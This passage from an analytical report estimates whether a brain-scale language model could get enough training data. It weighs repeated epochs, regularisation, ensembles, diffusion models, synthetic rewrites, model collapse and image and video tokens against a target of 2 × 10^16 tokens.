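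That extrapolation covers a factor of nearly 400,000 in model size, and some evidence suggests it is too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained for four epochs, Chai and Xiong's formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.03 per token, but the actual figure was about 0.01. The larger model had some protection against overfitting that the models in the grid lacked, so it is hard to tell whether its size or its training recipe explains the gap.

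Chai and Xiong's experiments are closer to the case of training 10^15 parameters on the indexed web. They trained eight models, from 14 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same billion tokens. The model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 epochs, and the model with 2 billion reached its lowest after 3.6. The largest model had two parameters per unique token, the same ratio as in the brain-scale case. If this ratio alone sets the best number of epochs, a brain-scale model could train on the indexed web about 3.6 times before it got worse, for a total of about 1.8 × 10^15 tokens.

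Experiments partly support relying on the ratio. In runs with 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed near four for models from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. On code, it fell from 3.1 to 2.5. However, the trend that Chai and Xiong fitted to the five largest of the eight models above (those with at least 127 million parameters) predicts about seven epochs at that ratio. These limits are therefore reliable only to within a factor of about two.

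### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Chai and Xiong used none of the standard regularisation methods, which limit overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the text keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, which became customary when models were trained on each text only once.

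Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model trained on 200 million tokens can get with unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for every model size. For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times higher, and the best number of epochs was eight. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as model size increased to 1.4 billion parameters, or seven parameters per token.

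The largest model performed as well as the ordinary recipe would have with 2.09 times as much text. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model raises the figure to 2.29.

Ensembles brought a larger gain. To build an ensemble, a developer trains several models separately on the same text, from different random starting points, and averages their predictions. The models make somewhat different mistakes, so averaging cancels some of them. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model of unlimited size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models performed as well as the ordinary recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. The extrapolated limit, for infinitely many infinitely large models, was 5.17 times as much text.

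The baseline for these comparisons already used the best number of epochs, so the gains are in addition to those from ordinary repetition. The gains were roughly constant for datasets between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and Kim and colleagues predict from fitted trends that they will persist for larger datasets. The indexed web is about 300,000 times larger than the largest dataset they tested.

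A brain-scale model trained on the indexed web would have two parameters per token, a ratio well within the range of these experiments, although the model would be larger than any tested in them. Kim and colleagues trained the members of their large ensembles for about 16 epochs. Training five models with 10^15 parameters each for 16 epochs on the indexed web would take 2.4 × 10^32 FLOP, only twice as much as training one model once on 2 × 10^16 fresh tokens. However, the developer would have to run all five models for every answer. In their small experiments, Kim and colleagues reduced this computation by training a single model partly on text from an ensemble of eight, and that model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

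They also tested the method by training an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three maths tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent. Part of this 17.5-fold saving in data came from better training settings. The single model used settings from an earlier paper, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

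### The tenfold claim

The research company Q Labs runs an open challenge to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with no limit on compute. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (March 2026) reported that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched what a standard model would reach with a billion tokens, a tenfold gain in data efficiency. One technique was to run the signal through some of the middle layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

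*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved on this. Instead of training about ten separate models, it started a few training runs and saved a copy of the model every two epochs. Within each two-epoch cycle, it raised the learning rate to move the model's parameters away from their previous values, then lowered it to let them settle. After a warm-up, each new copy also learned to imitate the previous copy's predictions. The company then used a small set of unseen text to set each copy's weight in the average. After 56 epochs, this method matched an ensemble of eight models trained for 256 epochs in total. With 960 epochs, the gain over the standard recipe rose to 12.9 times by loss and 16 times by average score on three simple tests.

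The two teams' multipliers have different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their ensembles with an ordinary recipe already tuned for repetition, while Mandal and colleagues compared theirs with nanochat, an open recipe for small models. The gap between 5 and 13 therefore does not mean that the second method extracts more than twice as much from the same text.

The gain also requires much more compute. At brain scale, 960 epochs over the indexed web would take 2.9 × 10^33 FLOP, about 24 times as much as one pass over 2 × 10^16 fresh tokens, before counting the repeated layers. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that running many copies for each prediction takes too much compute for many uses. They suggest training a single model to imitate the group but did not try it.

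### Diffusion models

Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts the next token, a masked diffusion model learns to predict hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and chooses different ones in every epoch, so the same passage keeps providing new prediction tasks.

In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary autoregressive models on between 25 and 100 million unique tokens. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. In the saturation formula, R* was about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. For diffusion models, repeated text was nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. If this held at brain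 scale, 40 epochs over the indexed web would be almost as good as 2 × 10^16 fresh tokens.

Diffusion models learn more slowly at first, however, and overtake ordinary models trained on the same text only above a certain amount of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that this threshold grows in proportion to the number of unique training tokens raised to the power 2.174. By their formula, the threshold for the indexed web is about 1.7 × 10^34 FLOP, some 140 times the compute needed to train an ordinary brain-scale model on 2 × 10^16 tokens.

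Diffusion models also need more training tokens for their size. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, estimated that a compute-optimal diffusion model with 15 billion parameters would train on 1.2 trillion tokens, or 80 per parameter. At that ratio, a brain-scale diffusion model would need 8 × 10^16 training tokens, or 160 epochs over the indexed web. But Ni and colleagues found that diffusion models eventually overfit too. The best number of epochs grows as U^0.39 and shrinks as N^0.55, where U is the number of unique tokens and N is the number of parameters. It is about 1,100 for 10 billion parameters and a trillion unique tokens. Extended to 10^15 parameters on the indexed web, the same rule gives only 22 epochs, far fewer than the 160 needed.

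Even the advantage on small datasets is in dispute. Prabhudesai and colleagues used weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters, and then increased the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
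| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

With strong weight decay, both kinds of model improved and the diffusion model's lead disappeared. The same happened at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The figures for diffusion models are upper bounds on their true loss, so the small difference in the second row does not show that ordinary models are better. But most of the original lead evidently arose because the ordinary models were too weakly regularised.

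Random masking still seems to help a little on its own. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens masked, and added the two losses. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across their experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens, masking helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. It requires more compute during training but not when running the finished model.

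### Larger models lose more from a shortage of text

Xu and colleagues also tested the Chinchilla formula on models trained for many epochs. The formula has separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, so it predicts that halving the text raises the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their runs, the loss rose more in the large models. They proposed a different law, SoftQ, in which the effects of model size and amount of text depend on each other. SoftQ has five fitted constants, as many as the Chinchilla formula, and it predicted the loss better than both that formula and the saturation law, on their own runs and on those of Kim and colleagues.

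If a shortage of text hurts larger models more than smaller ones, enlarging a model to brain scale without adding text improves it by less than the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what each team held fixed. If every model trains on the same text, larger models have a higher z and tolerate fewer epochs. If the amount of text grows with the model, z and the best number of epochs barely change. Chai and Xiong use this to reconcile several older results. One study, which gave all its models the same text, reported that repetition harms larger models more. Another found severe damage from repeating a tiny part of a dataset a hundred times, and z for that part is very high. The four-epoch result from Muennighoff and colleagues, at about 20 training tokens per parameter, corresponds to a z of only 0.6.

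Differences in the training recipe account for much of the remaining disagreement. In Chai and Xiong's fit, with no weight decay, the most useful model for a fixed amount of text has only about 0.3 parameters per unique token. Kim and colleagues' models were still improving at seven parameters per unique token. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that strong weight decay could change their limits, and their prediction covers only models with at least five training tokens per parameter. The other experiments reached more extreme ratios, so they are more relevant to a developer training a very large model on too little text. Chai and Xiong's limits are a better guide if the developer trains without regularisation.

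These experiments were too small to settle which recipe would work at brain scale. The largest model they used to compare repeated and fresh text had 8.7 billion parameters, and a brain-scale model with 10^15 would have about 115,000 times as many. Meta's Galactica, a 2022 science model with 120 billion parameters, kept improving through 4.25 epochs, but Meta did not train a version on fresh text for comparison. In the experiments with strong weight decay and ensembles, the models trained from scratch had at most 1.8 billion parameters. A team can try dozens of settings at these sizes, but a developer training a model with 10^15 parameters could make at most one attempt, and would have to choose the weight decay and number of epochs based on much smaller runs.

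### What repetition adds to the supply of text

In practice, developers would repeat filtered text, about 10^14 distinct tokens, rather than the whole indexed web. The table applies the multipliers from the experiments to both datasets, optimistically assuming that they hold at any scale. To reach 2 × 10^16 tokens, a developer would need a multiplier of 40 for the indexed web or 200 for the filtered text.

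| Method | Multiplier | Indexed web (5 × 10^14) | Filtered text (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues | 3.7 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 3.7 × 10^14 |
| Unlimited epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues | 16.4 | 8.2 × 10^15 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 5.5 epochs, Chai and Xiong | 3.3 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| The same, with the ideal ensembles of Kim and colleagues | 17 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
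| Saved copies over 960 epochs, Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 | 6.5 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 |

The fourth row is the product of 3.3 and 5.17, which is a rough way to combine results from different recipes. Its close agreement with the second row is a coincidence.

Applying these multipliers to the effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens would count repetition twice. That stock already includes a roughly fourfold increase for repetition, which is why it nearly matches the first row's figure for filtered text. Multiplying 400 trillion by a further 16.4 would give 6.6 × 10^15 tokens, four times the maximum under the saturation law. Applied to the filtered text, the largest multiplier in the table gives 1.7 × 10^15 tokens, about a twelfth of the brain-scale requirement.

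## What experiments on synthetic data show

A developer can have another model rewrite a page in forty ways, or write new pages altogether, instead of training on the same page forty times. The supply of this synthetic data has no obvious limit. Writing 2 × 10^16 tokens would take far less than 1 percent of the compute needed to train a dense brain-scale model on them, so the main constraint is how much a model can learn from them. In experiments that compared synthetic text with plain repetition, synthetic text made a fixed amount of human text go 1.5 to 1.8 times further when measured by loss, and 3 to 9 times further when measured by test scores.

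### Three ways to make training text

The most common method is rewriting, in which the model that writes the data, called the generator, rewrites a real page in new words or a new format. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), for example, the generator turned a sentence about the military origins of the Delphi method, a technique for pooling expert opinion, into a question and one-line answer about where the method came from. A faithful rewrite adds no facts, but it can still help because a model trained on only one wording of a fact often fails to use that fact in another.

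A generator can also write a textbook chapter or story from its own knowledge, given little more than a topic. Both the facts and the mistakes in the text come from the generator's training. A student model trained on this text learns new facts only if the generator's training data included something missing from the student's own data. The student may also learn conclusions that follow from known facts but that nobody had written down.

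In mathematics and programming, software can often check answers. The generator attempts a problem many times, a program runs the code or checks the proof, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass. The new information comes from the checker, which identifies the correct attempts.

A model doesn't extract everything in its training text, and rewriting the text may make some of the rest easier to learn. This would be consistent with the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no processing of a dataset can add information about the world the data came from, because the model would be learning information already in the text. Experiments are needed to determine whether rewriting helps and by how much.

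### The cost and rate of writing 2 × 10^16 tokens

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. A generator with 10^12 active parameters would therefore need 2 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^16 = 4 × 10^28 FLOP to write the whole training set of 2 × 10^16 tokens. That is about 0.03 percent of the 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP needed to train the dense brain-scale model. The share is about 1 percent for the sparse model in the forum estimate, which needs 1.1 × 10^16 tokens and 2 × 10^30 FLOP of training.

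Rewriting takes more compute than writing from scratch, because the generator also has to read the original. In one Stanford experiment, web pages averaged 1,243 tokens and rewrites averaged 708. At those lengths, reading and writing together take about 2.8 times as much compute as writing alone. A much smaller generator may be good enough, though. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared rewrites by Llama 3 models of three sizes. Rewrites from the 8-billion-parameter model were better training data than those from the 3-billion one, but the 70-billion model did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse. Writing 2 × 10^16 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the training compute of the largest Llama 3.

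Speed was a more serious obstacle in 2024. Interconnects' *People use AI more than you think* quotes a post from that February in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or 125 billion tokens. At that rate, OpenAI would need about 440 years to generate the required data.

Companies now report much larger numbers, but these count all the tokens their models process, including the prompts and documents the models read. OpenAI (2025) reported that its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, processed 6 billion tokens a minute. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* reports 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across Google's products in May 2026. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October Alphabet's model APIs alone were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40 percent more than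 three months earlier. *'Today, the token economy is emerging'* (Hale, 2026) gives a figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for China as a whole.

| Reported figure | Tokens per day | Time to reach 2 × 10^16 | Time if a tenth is output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, output only, February 2024 | 1.25 × 10^11 | 440 years | (already output) |
| OpenAI's API, October 2025 | 8.6 × 10^12 | 6.3 years | 63 years |
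| Alphabet's APIs, October 2026 | 4.6 × 10^13 | 1.2 years | 12 years |
| All Google products, May 2026 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 6 months | 5 years |
| All AI use in China, July 2026 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 5 months | 4 years |

The one-tenth in the last column is a rough guess. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* warned that an earlier Google total mostly measured computing effort, not use, but computing effort is the more useful measure here. Even on the cautious assumption, the largest operators already have enough capacity to write a brain-scale training set within about five years, if they used it for nothing else.

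### Model collapse

The best-known objection to training on synthetic data is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits.

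A much simpler model shows why this happens. Suppose the model only estimates people's average height, using a random sample of n people. Its expected squared error is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of heights. The model then generates n heights around its estimate, with the same variance, and the next model averages those. The second model has the first one's error plus an independent sampling error of the same size, so its expected squared error is 2σ²/n. After G generations it is Gσ²/n, which grows without limit.

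Now suppose each model trains on the original sample plus everything that earlier models made up. The newest batch is only 1/G of the data at generation G, so its sampling error adds just σ²/(nG²). The total is

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first model. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in experiments with generative models. When synthetic data replaced the real data the error kept growing, and when it accumulated alongside the real data the error stayed bounded.

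Developers are in the accumulating case, since they can keep old copies of the web however many pages AI writes from now on. In the height example, keeping the real data stops the damage from growing, but the made-up heights never improve the estimate. The first model, which was fitted only to real people's heights, is more accurate than any of its successors. A language model's unfiltered samples could be just as useless to a student model that has already learned all it can from the same text.

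Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They analysed a simplified model mathematically, holding the total amount of data fixed, and found that a mixture generally does worse than real data alone unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The harm was greater for larger models once the synthetic data differed significantly from the real data. This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's because the two teams defined collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues meant an error that grows without bound, while Dohmatob and colleagues meant any lasting loss of performance compared with training on the same quantity of real data, which is not an option for a developer who has run out of real text. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) traces much of the dispute to such differences in definition.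 It also points out that when data accumulates, the share of real data can fall towards zero without the error growing without bound.

That matters for a brain-scale training set because little of its data would be real. One pass through the indexed web, 5 × 10^14 tokens, would supply 2.5 percent of it.

### Rewritten text in a mixture

Kang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran the largest controlled comparison of synthetic and natural text. They trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model generated three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in clear, Wikipedia-like English; pages rewritten as questions and answers; and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the crawl.

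For models with a billion parameters, they fitted the loss as

L(D) = B/D^β + E

with separate constants for each mixture. The curves, fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4 percent. Rewritten text by itself was no better than the raw crawl, and textbooks by themselves were clearly worse. Mixtures did better. With one-third rewritten text and two-thirds crawl, a model reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at the larger data budgets. The mixture with Wikipedia-style rewrites also had the lowest fitted E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

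A fivefold to tenfold speed-up, taken at face value, would nearly eliminate the data shortage. A brain-scale model would then need only 2 to 4 × 10^15 training tokens. About 1.3 to 2.7 × 10^15 of these would be natural text, which three to five passes through the indexed web would supply.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this gain. The raw crawl is full of spam and broken pages, and rewriting partly cleans this up, as an ordinary filter would. The rule of 20 comes from text that DeepMind had already cleaned, so the rule probably already reflects much of this gain. Kang and colleagues also found signs that synthetic text helps large models less. When they held the data at 50 billion tokens and extrapolated to bigger models, purely rewritten text did worse than the crawl, and a mixture with two-thirds rewritten text did slightly worse than one with a third.

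To find the best share, they trained some 400 further models. For Wikipedia-style rewrites it was consistently about 30 percent. For questions and answers it fell from about 50 percent towards 30 as models and datasets grew, and for textbooks it was often below 5 percent in the smaller runs. (The search tested 20 and 50 percent but nothing in between, so 30 is approximate.)

The best share of synthetic text is much higher than 30 percent for a developer who has run out of fresh human text. That developer is choosing between a synthetic token and a repeated one. In these experiments, fresh human text was always available, so every synthetic token replaced a fresh human one. If 30 percent were a fixed limit, synthetic text would barely matter at brain scale. The indexed web could support a mixture of only 7 × 10^14 tokens in a single pass, and filling 70 percent of a set of 2 × 10^16 tokens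 would take 28 passes.

### How many fresh tokens synthetic text replaces

Two teams studied that choice in 2026. Kim, Kotha and colleagues, in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, built on the ensemble experiments with 200 million tokens. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 164,000 web pages. By tuning the number of epochs and the weight decay, they reduced the loss on unseen web text to 3.55, the lowest they could reach by repeating the pages. Then they added rewrites of every page by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. More rewrites always helped, but the gain flattened out at about 32 per page, with a loss of 3.41. Matching that loss without rewrites would have taken 1.48 times as much real text.

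Joining related text into "megadocs" got more from the same pages. One version strings together all the rewrites of a page and puts the original at the end, which raised the multiplier to 1.64. The other splits the original page into pieces and inserts between them the generator's reasoning about how each piece leads to the next, which raised it to 1.80. Both helped mainly by letting the student train about five times longer before it overfitted, making 32 passes through the real pages instead of 16. At the best settings, 90 percent of the training mix was synthetic, against 75 percent for ordinary rewrites.

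These multipliers imply that it takes many synthetic tokens to replace one fresh token. Thirty-two rewrites of each of 164,000 pages, at 708 tokens per rewrite, come to 3.7 billion tokens. They replaced 96 million fresh tokens, or one for every 39 synthetic tokens. The inserted reasoning did better, replacing one for every 14. If that rate held for the indexed web, a developer would generate 5.5 × 10^15 tokens of reasoning and gain the equivalent of 4 × 10^14 tokens of new text, far less than the shortfall of almost 2 × 10^16.

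Yu and Xiong report far higher values. Their system, SynPro, trains its generators by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. It rewards good writing, faithfulness to the source page, and usefulness to the student at its current stage. Whenever the student stops improving, SynPro retrains the generators and writes a new batch. Yu and Xiong then estimated how much fresh text, read once, would give the same average score on nine tests of knowledge and common sense.

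| Student's parameters | Real tokens | Value with repetition only | Value with SynPro | SynPro value per real token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 25 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 43 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 56 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 26 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 18 |

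The model with 1.1 billion parameters processed 56.8 billion tokens in total, so by this measure a token from the mixture was as good as a fresh one. Some of the multipliers exceed the 40 needed to train a brain-scale model on the indexed web.

However, the trends in the table suggest that the multiplier would be smaller for a brain-scale model. In the three rows where real text is a tenth of the compute-optimal amount, the multiplier falls from 43 to 26 to 18 as the student grows fivefold. For the 400-million-parameter student, it also falls as real text gets scarcer. A brain-scale model would be 500,000 times larger than the largest student, and the indexed web is only 2.5 percent of what it needs, a worse shortage than any in these experiments.

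Test scores also make synthetic data look better than loss does. SynPro turns pages into questions and answers, and most of the nine tests consist of questions. To help measure how useful a text is, it uses FLAN, a collection of instruction-and-answer tasks that doesn't overlap with the tests but resembles them in form. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz, the 1.1-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 percent, compared with 40.6 percent for a model trained on an equal amount of entirely fresh text. On HellaSwag, which is closer to predicting ordinary text because it asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, the student scored 49.2 percent and the fresh-text model 52.6. Repetition alone gave 45.9 percent on HellaSwag, so synthetic text closed only about half the gap. A developer who cares mainly about answering questions might reasonably prefer Yu and Xiong's measure, but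 the rule of 20 is about loss, so the lower multipliers of Kim and colleagues apply to it.

Those multipliers can be combined with the ones for repetition. The factor is 3.3 for five and a half epochs, 5.17 for ideal ensembles and 1.8 for inserted reasoning, which gives a product of about 31. That would make the indexed web worth 1.5 × 10^16 tokens, three-quarters of the requirement, and the filtered text worth 3.1 × 10^15, about 15 percent. Kim and colleagues provide some support for multiplying the factors. They found that synthetic text lowered the loss of an unlimited ensemble by at least 0.12, nearly as much as rewriting lowered the loss of a single model. But the factors come from small models with different recipes, and multiplying them assumes that none shrinks with scale.

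### Whether the generator is supplying the knowledge

In these experiments, the generator was trained on far more text than the student. Llama 3's training set was about 75,000 times as large as Kim and colleagues' dataset. If the student improved mostly by acquiring knowledge from the generator's extra text, the gain would disappear at brain scale, where the generator could not be trained on more human text than the student.

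Kim and colleagues give several reasons to expect synthetic text to help even when the generator is no more capable than the student. When they made the student five times larger and kept the same generator, synthetic text helped more, even though the student was now closer to the generator in ability. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, Llama 3.1 improved at a factual task by training on rewrites it had produced itself. And in computer vision, crude alterations such as blurring an image help models of almost every size, although blurring adds no knowledge.

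Yu and Xiong's results also suggest that the student isn't mainly absorbing the generator's facts. Without the faithfulness reward, their generator could add facts it had learned in its own training, and the value of the data for the smallest student fell from 34.1 to 13.8 billion tokens. Training with the reward raised the share of faithful questions and answers from 35 to 96 percent. Kang and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than one with 8 billion, which suggests the same conclusion, since the larger model has learned more facts.

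The generator may still contribute its command of language, which it needs to rewrite a page faithfully and which it learned from trillions of tokens. This should worry the developer of a brain-scale model less than missing facts would, because existing models already write well enough.

Kim and colleagues also tested synthetic text from a model that had trained on the same data as the student and wrote without a source page. Adding this text improved a single student, but an unlimited ensemble of such students had a predicted loss of 3.32, compared with 3.31 for an ensemble trained without synthetic text. Like the made-up heights, the text added nothing that the original data could not provide.

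### Text that a checker has verified

A program that checks answers avoids this problem because it can identify correct answers when the generator can't do so reliably. Suppose a generator solves a hard problem once in every 1,000 attempts. Learning which attempt succeeded provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits of information. That is only about a hundredth of a bit per token for a 1,000-token solution, but all of it concerns something the generator usually gets wrong.

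Bits may also be the wrong unit for what a student learns from synthetic data. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, even though the product determines them completely. A dataset of worked factorisations therefore contains no information that the rules of arithmetic lack, but a student could still learn a lot from it. Kim and colleagues cite similar reasoning to explain why megadocs work better when the original page comes last. Condensing a detailed page into a rewrite is easy, so the student may learn more from having to produce the page from the rewrite. The clearest demonstration is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned to play chess at a superhuman level entirely from games against itself, with the rules as its only checker.

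Verified data could be practically unlimited in mathematics, programming and games, but it is less clear what other data it would replace. A general language model's loss depends on many details that no checker can produce, such as the date of an obscure battle or the way people in one town talk. Kang, Kim and Yu's teams all worked with rewritten or freely written prose, so their exchange rates don't cover verified solutions.

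Generating verified tokens also takes more compute, because the model must generate the failed attempts too, and harder problems produce more of them. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, generating 2 × 10^16 verified tokens with 10^12 active parameters takes 4 × 10^31 FLOP. This is a third of the compute needed to train the dense brain-scale model and 20 times the compute needed to train the sparse one.

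### What developers disclose

Few developers say how much of their training data is synthetic, but Arcee reports that nearly half of Trinity Large's training tokens were. Microsoft's Phi models made textbook-style data popular. Kang and colleagues note that the report on Phi-4 attributes better reasoning to this data but also reports weak factual grounding and a greater risk of made-up answers. They also say that Meta has used synthetic reasoning data in a separate stage after the main training.

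In a 2024 interview at a United Nations summit, quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation*, Altman said that OpenAI had experimented with generating large amounts of synthetic data. But he said it would be "very strange" if the best method turned out to be generating something like a quadrillion synthetic tokens and training on them. The main question for him was how to learn more from less data. A quadrillion (10^15) tokens is a twentieth of what the dense brain-scale model needs, and Trinity's 8 trillion synthetic tokens are less than 1 percent of a quadrillion.

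Since then, developers have begun to use synthetic text routinely in training, and some have stopped using web pages. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, an open training set of entirely synthetic text generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model with 600 million parameters that trained on synthetic data was better at calling software tools than Google's FunctionGemma, which has 270 million parameters and trained on 6 trillion tokens. However, the first model had more than twice as many parameters, and tool use is a narrow skill for which developers can write examples directly.

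## What images, video and newly recorded data could add

Rewriting a page adds few facts to it, but photographs and videos show many things that nobody has written down. How much of the 2 × 10^16 tokens needed by the dense brain-scale model they could supply depends on how many tokens each image counts as. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the world's images and video are equivalent to about 1.65 × 10^15 tokens of text, a twelfth of the requirement. At the number of tokens per image that some existing models use, they would cover all of it. However, in the one study that measured the effect, adding images reduced the amount of text needed by about a tenth at most.

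### How a picture becomes tokens

A Transformer works on lists of numbers, one for each text token. To feed the model a picture, a program cuts it into square patches, and a small first layer turns the pixels of each patch into a list of the same length. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) used images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 14 by 14, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens per image. Doubling the image's height and width would make 1,024 tokens, and using 32-by-32 patches instead would make 49. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 1,536 tokens per image, but lowered the limit to 512 when several images shared a prompt.

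Other models compress the image into codes from a fixed list, much like a vocabulary. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* collects several examples. Chameleon-34B, a Meta model, uses 1,024 codes for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. One encoder from 2024 uses 32 codes for an image of 256 by 256 pixels. Its list has 2^11 codes, so each code holds 11 bits. A text tokenizer typically has 2^16 tokens, which gives 16 bits per token, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens. At the low end, an older study estimated that an image of 32 by 32 pixels adds about as much information to its caption as two or three more words would.

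The choice matters even more for video. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, used one small frame per second. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, plan to use everything their robots' cameras record. At their conversion rates, that is between 15,000 and 59,000 tokens per camera per second.

### How much there is

Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as 30 tokens, the geometric mean of about 3, from the study of tiny images, and the several hundred that image encoders often use. They assumed that people have been taking photographs at the current rate of about a trillion a year for ten years, which makes 10^13 images, or 300 trillion tokens. This total includes photographs that never leave someone's phone, so the public stock must be smaller.

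For video, the paper starts from YouTube, where people upload 500 hours every minute, or about 10^12 seconds a year. Ten years of uploads make 10^13 seconds. YouTube has about 7 percent of internet traffic, so the paper divides by 0.07 to estimate all the video online. The published total of 1,350 trillion tokens assumes 10 tokens per second of video, but the paper's stated rate is 30, which would give about 4,000 trillion.

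The whole web has 3,100 trillion tokens of text. Adding 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video brings the total to about 4.8 × 10^15, a little under a quarter of 2 × 10^16. At 30 tokens per second of video, the total would be 7.5 × 10^15, or 37 percent. Both totals include private messages.

Epoch AI published a lower estimate later in 2024. It also counts 10^13 images, but only 10^13 seconds of video, based on 14 billion YouTube videos with an average length of ten minutes. The estimates differ mainly because the first treats the 7 percent traffic figure as YouTube's share of all video, while the second treats it as a sign that YouTube is already so large that the rest of the internet cannot hold much more. Traffic measures what people watch rather than how much video exists, so it is weak evidence for either interpretation.

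At 22 tokens per image or second of video (stated range 2 to 290), the later estimate comes to about 440 trillion tokens, close to the amount of text on the indexed web. The table applies different rates to the same 2 × 10^13 images and seconds of video.

| Tokens per image or second | Where the rate comes from | Total tokens | Share of 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bottom of the later estimate's range | 4 × 10^13 | 0.2% |
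| 22 | Its central rate | 4.4 × 10^14 | 2% |
| 256 | Small images in 14-pixel patches | 5.1 × 10^15 | 26% |
| 1,024 | Chameleon-34B | 2 × 10^16 | 100% |

Every row covers the same pictures. The higher rates preserve more detail, but they also use many tokens on patches that look much like their neighbours, and the model needs compute to process every token. Video is especially repetitive. Epoch AI notes that a second of compressed high-definition video takes up about a tenth of the storage of one high-resolution photograph.

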